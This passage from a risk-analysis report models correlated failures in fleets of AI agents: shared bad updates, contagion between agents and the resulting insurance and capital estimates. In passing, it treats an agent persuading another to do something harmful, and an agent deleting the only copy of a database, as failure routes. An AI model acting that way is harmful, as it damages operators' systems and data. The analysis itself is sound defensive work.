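The size of the floor depends on how many agents the shock can reach. For irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a database, Nagaraj and Lee prove that the part of the floor above the baseline is proportional to the exposed share of the fleet. Operators can lower this part by removing the agents' permission to take the action or by exposing fewer agents, but not by reviewing actions afterwards, when the harm is already done. A staged update can reduce the number of agents exposed to a fault. If a bad update makes 60% of exposed agents fail, an operator who installs it on 20 of 100 agents first and notices the fault before continuing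 loses about 12 agents instead of 60.

Their result about infection is separate and does not require a common shock. If the reproduction number R is above 1, an outbreak can reach a share S of a large fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−RS)

At R = 2, an outbreak reaches 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into four sealed groups limits this to 20% if the outbreak starts in only one group, but an attacker who can start it in all four can still reach 80%.

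Nagaraj and Lee add that operators may measure R too narrowly. A fault can spread through shared tools and passwords, but one agent can also persuade another to do something harmful. If the first route contributes 0.8 to R and the second contributes 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. An audit of only the tools and passwords would put R at 0.8, below 1. Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent infected by either route can spread the fault by both.

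Agents' losses can rise together even if the agents have no base model in common. Suppose an agent's loss depends partly on what the other agents do, with a fraction λ of the average loss passing through to each of them. The fleet's average loss is then μ/(1 − λ). If agents defer to one another more under stress, so that λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the average loss rises from 1.1μ to 2.5μ for the whole fleet at once. Nagaraj and Lee describe the rise in λ as an untested conjecture, which justifies running an experiment but not using these figures in an estimate.

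The same caution applies to all their numbers. They state that the parameters are illustrative and that estimating them from real deployments is still the main open problem. Their work supports including a shared event in the model, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often one will happen or how many agents it will hit.

### The Davis-Lo model with a shared event

The simplest amendment adds such an event to the Davis-Lo model. With probability s, a shared event occurs in a month and makes each agent fail with probability c. In all other months, the original model applies. The chance of at least h failures is

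P(L ≥ h) = s · P(Binomial(n, c) ≥ h) + (1 − s) · P(Davis-Lo(n, p, q) ≥ h)

and the overall failure rate is sc + (1 − s)m, where m is the Davis-Lo failure rate.

In this version, agents that fail in the shared event infect nobody. If they can infect others, the first term should be a Davis-Lo probability with c in place of p. The whole model is then a Davis-Lo model whose direct failure probability is p in most months and c in a few. It is a special case of Rullière and colleagues' extension, in which p is drawn at random, but is easier to explain to someone who has to choose the numbers.

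The shared event nearly always accounts for most of the probability of very large losses. With p = 1% and q = 5%, ordinary months contribute 2 in 10 million to the chance of 50 or more failures. An event with c = 60% almost always causes at least 50 failures, so it contributes more than ordinary months unless it happens less than about once in 390,000 years, and nobody could be confident that a bad update is that rare.

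Infection still matters for moderate losses. The chance of 20 or more failures in an ordinary month is 2.8%, and a shared event that occurs once in 200 months adds only half a percentage point. An operator whose support staff can handle 15 failed agents but not 20 should therefore measure q carefully, even if shared events cause nearly all the catastrophes.

Infection also matters when a shared event is too small to be a catastrophe by itself. If c is 20%, the chance that the event alone makes at least 50 of the 100 agents fail is about 2 in 100 billion. Infection with q = 5% raises that chance to 98%. With the same q, the chance is 84% for c = 15%, 36% for c = 10% and 1.4% for c = 5%. Infection lowers the c needed for a 50% chance from nearly 50% to a little over 11%. When c is above 60%, infection makes almost no difference to whether half the agents fail, but it can raise the number of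 failures from 60 to nearly 100.

Leaving out the shared event also distorts the estimate of q. Suppose the fleet's true long-run failure rate is 5.78% and its correlation is 0.056, and one month in 200 has a bad update with c = 60% and no further infection. To produce those figures, p must be 1.65% and q must be 2.5% in the ordinary months. An analyst who attributed all the correlation to infection would get q = 5%, twice the true value, and would still underestimate the chance of 50 or more failures by a factor of about 23,000.

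### Reporting a range

An operator can roughly estimate p and q from ordinary months, but can learn almost nothing about s from a short record. The earlier calculation for Anthropic's routing error gave monthly failure rates of about 10% to 63%, which are a rough guide to c. A range of 10% to 60% is therefore reasonable for c in this example, though another fleet could need a different range.

The table gives the chance of 50 or more failures in a month for events that occur once in 2,000, 200 or 20 months. The rows with infection use q = 5%, and ordinary months have p = 1% and q = 5% in every row.

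| Share hit directly (c) | Infection after the event? | s = 1 in 2,000 | s = 1 in 200 | s = 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 0.00002% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| 10% | Yes | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 40% | No | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.14% |
| 40% | Yes | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 60% | Yes or no | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

The estimated risk for this fleet thus ranges from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 20, which is too wide to be useful. The table shows what to investigate to narrow it. If c could be 40%, finding out whether the affected agents would infect others changes the estimate by a factor of about 37. If c is 60%, that work would change almost nothing, and the operator should instead study how often bad updates happen and how many agents receive them at once.

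Averaging the table into one number would hide this. Giving the three values of s equal weight would produce an average of 1.9%, with 90% of it coming from the highest value. Each column should instead come with a reason for taking it seriously. For s = 1 in 20, the reason could be that a fleet with events at this rate has a 29% chance of going two years without one, so a clean record is only weak evidence against that value.

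Atwood (1987) published uncertainty in this form in *Distributions for Binomial Failure Rate Parameters*, which tabulated distributions for the model's four parameters so that an analyst could calculate bounds on the rate of almost any multiple failure. Those distributions came from reports of events at nuclear plants. Until comparable data exist for agents, engineers who know how the provider tests and releases updates have to set the limits of a range, and the report should name these engineers and record their reasons.

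The range should also cover p and q, because ordinary months matter for moderate losses. A combination of the highest plausible values of every parameter should be checked against the record. With s = 1 in 20 and c = 60%, for example, shared events alone would cause an average of three failures a month. An operator with ten years of data and no shared events could reject that combination, since the chance of 120 months without one would be only 0.2%.

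### What the range means for each use

The wide range for s has a limited effect on the pricing of expected loss unless s is high. If the 5.78% failure rate comes from a record with no shared event and each failure costs $1,000, the monthly expected loss without such events is $5,780. With c = 60% and no further infection, it rises to $5,810 for s = 1 in 2,000, to $6,050 for 1 in 200 and to $8,490 for 1 in 20. An insurer could cover the first two increases with a small extra charge, but a policy priced that way would be badly underpriced if s were 1 in 20.

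Limits on accumulation depend far more on the choice of model. At the once-in-100-years level (one month in 1,200), the original Davis-Lo fleet has 31 failures, the matched beta mixture has 38, and the one-event model has 100. Even knowing the failure rate and the correlation exactly would therefore leave the required capital uncertain by a factor of three.

In the amended model with c = 60%, the value at risk at the one-in-1,200-months level is about 34 failures if s is 1 in 2,000 and 65 if s is 1 in 200. The two differ so much because value at risk barely reflects events rarer than its own level, however severe they are. When s is 1 in 2,000, the average over the worst one in 1,200 months, which does include the rare event, is about 50 failures. An insurer should therefore set its limit from that average or from a named scenario, such as "60% of all agents on this base model fail in one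 month", rather than from a single percentile.

The choice between fleet designs depends on infection. Without infection, moving half the agents to a second base model cuts the chance of 50 or more failures from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 40,000. But if the two halves still exchange messages and q is 5% for every pair, a bad update to either base model makes about 30 agents fail directly, and these infect most of the other 70, so total failures average about 85. The chance of 50 or more failures then doubles to 1 in 100, because either of the two base models can have a bad update.

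This reversal can happen even when the infection probability is low. With 30 direct failures, q = 1.1% is enough for roughly even odds of reaching 50. A second model may be less likely than another copy to pick up the first one's errors, which would lower q between the halves, but the operator would have to test that. Cutting the links between the halves is safer, as long as they also receive their updates separately.

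Cutting links without adding a second base model helps only against milder events. For an event with c = 10%, it lowers the chance of losing half the fleet from 36% to almost zero. For an event with c = 60%, the chance stays at about 98%. An operator who can take only one of the two measures therefore needs at least a rough estimate of c to choose between them.
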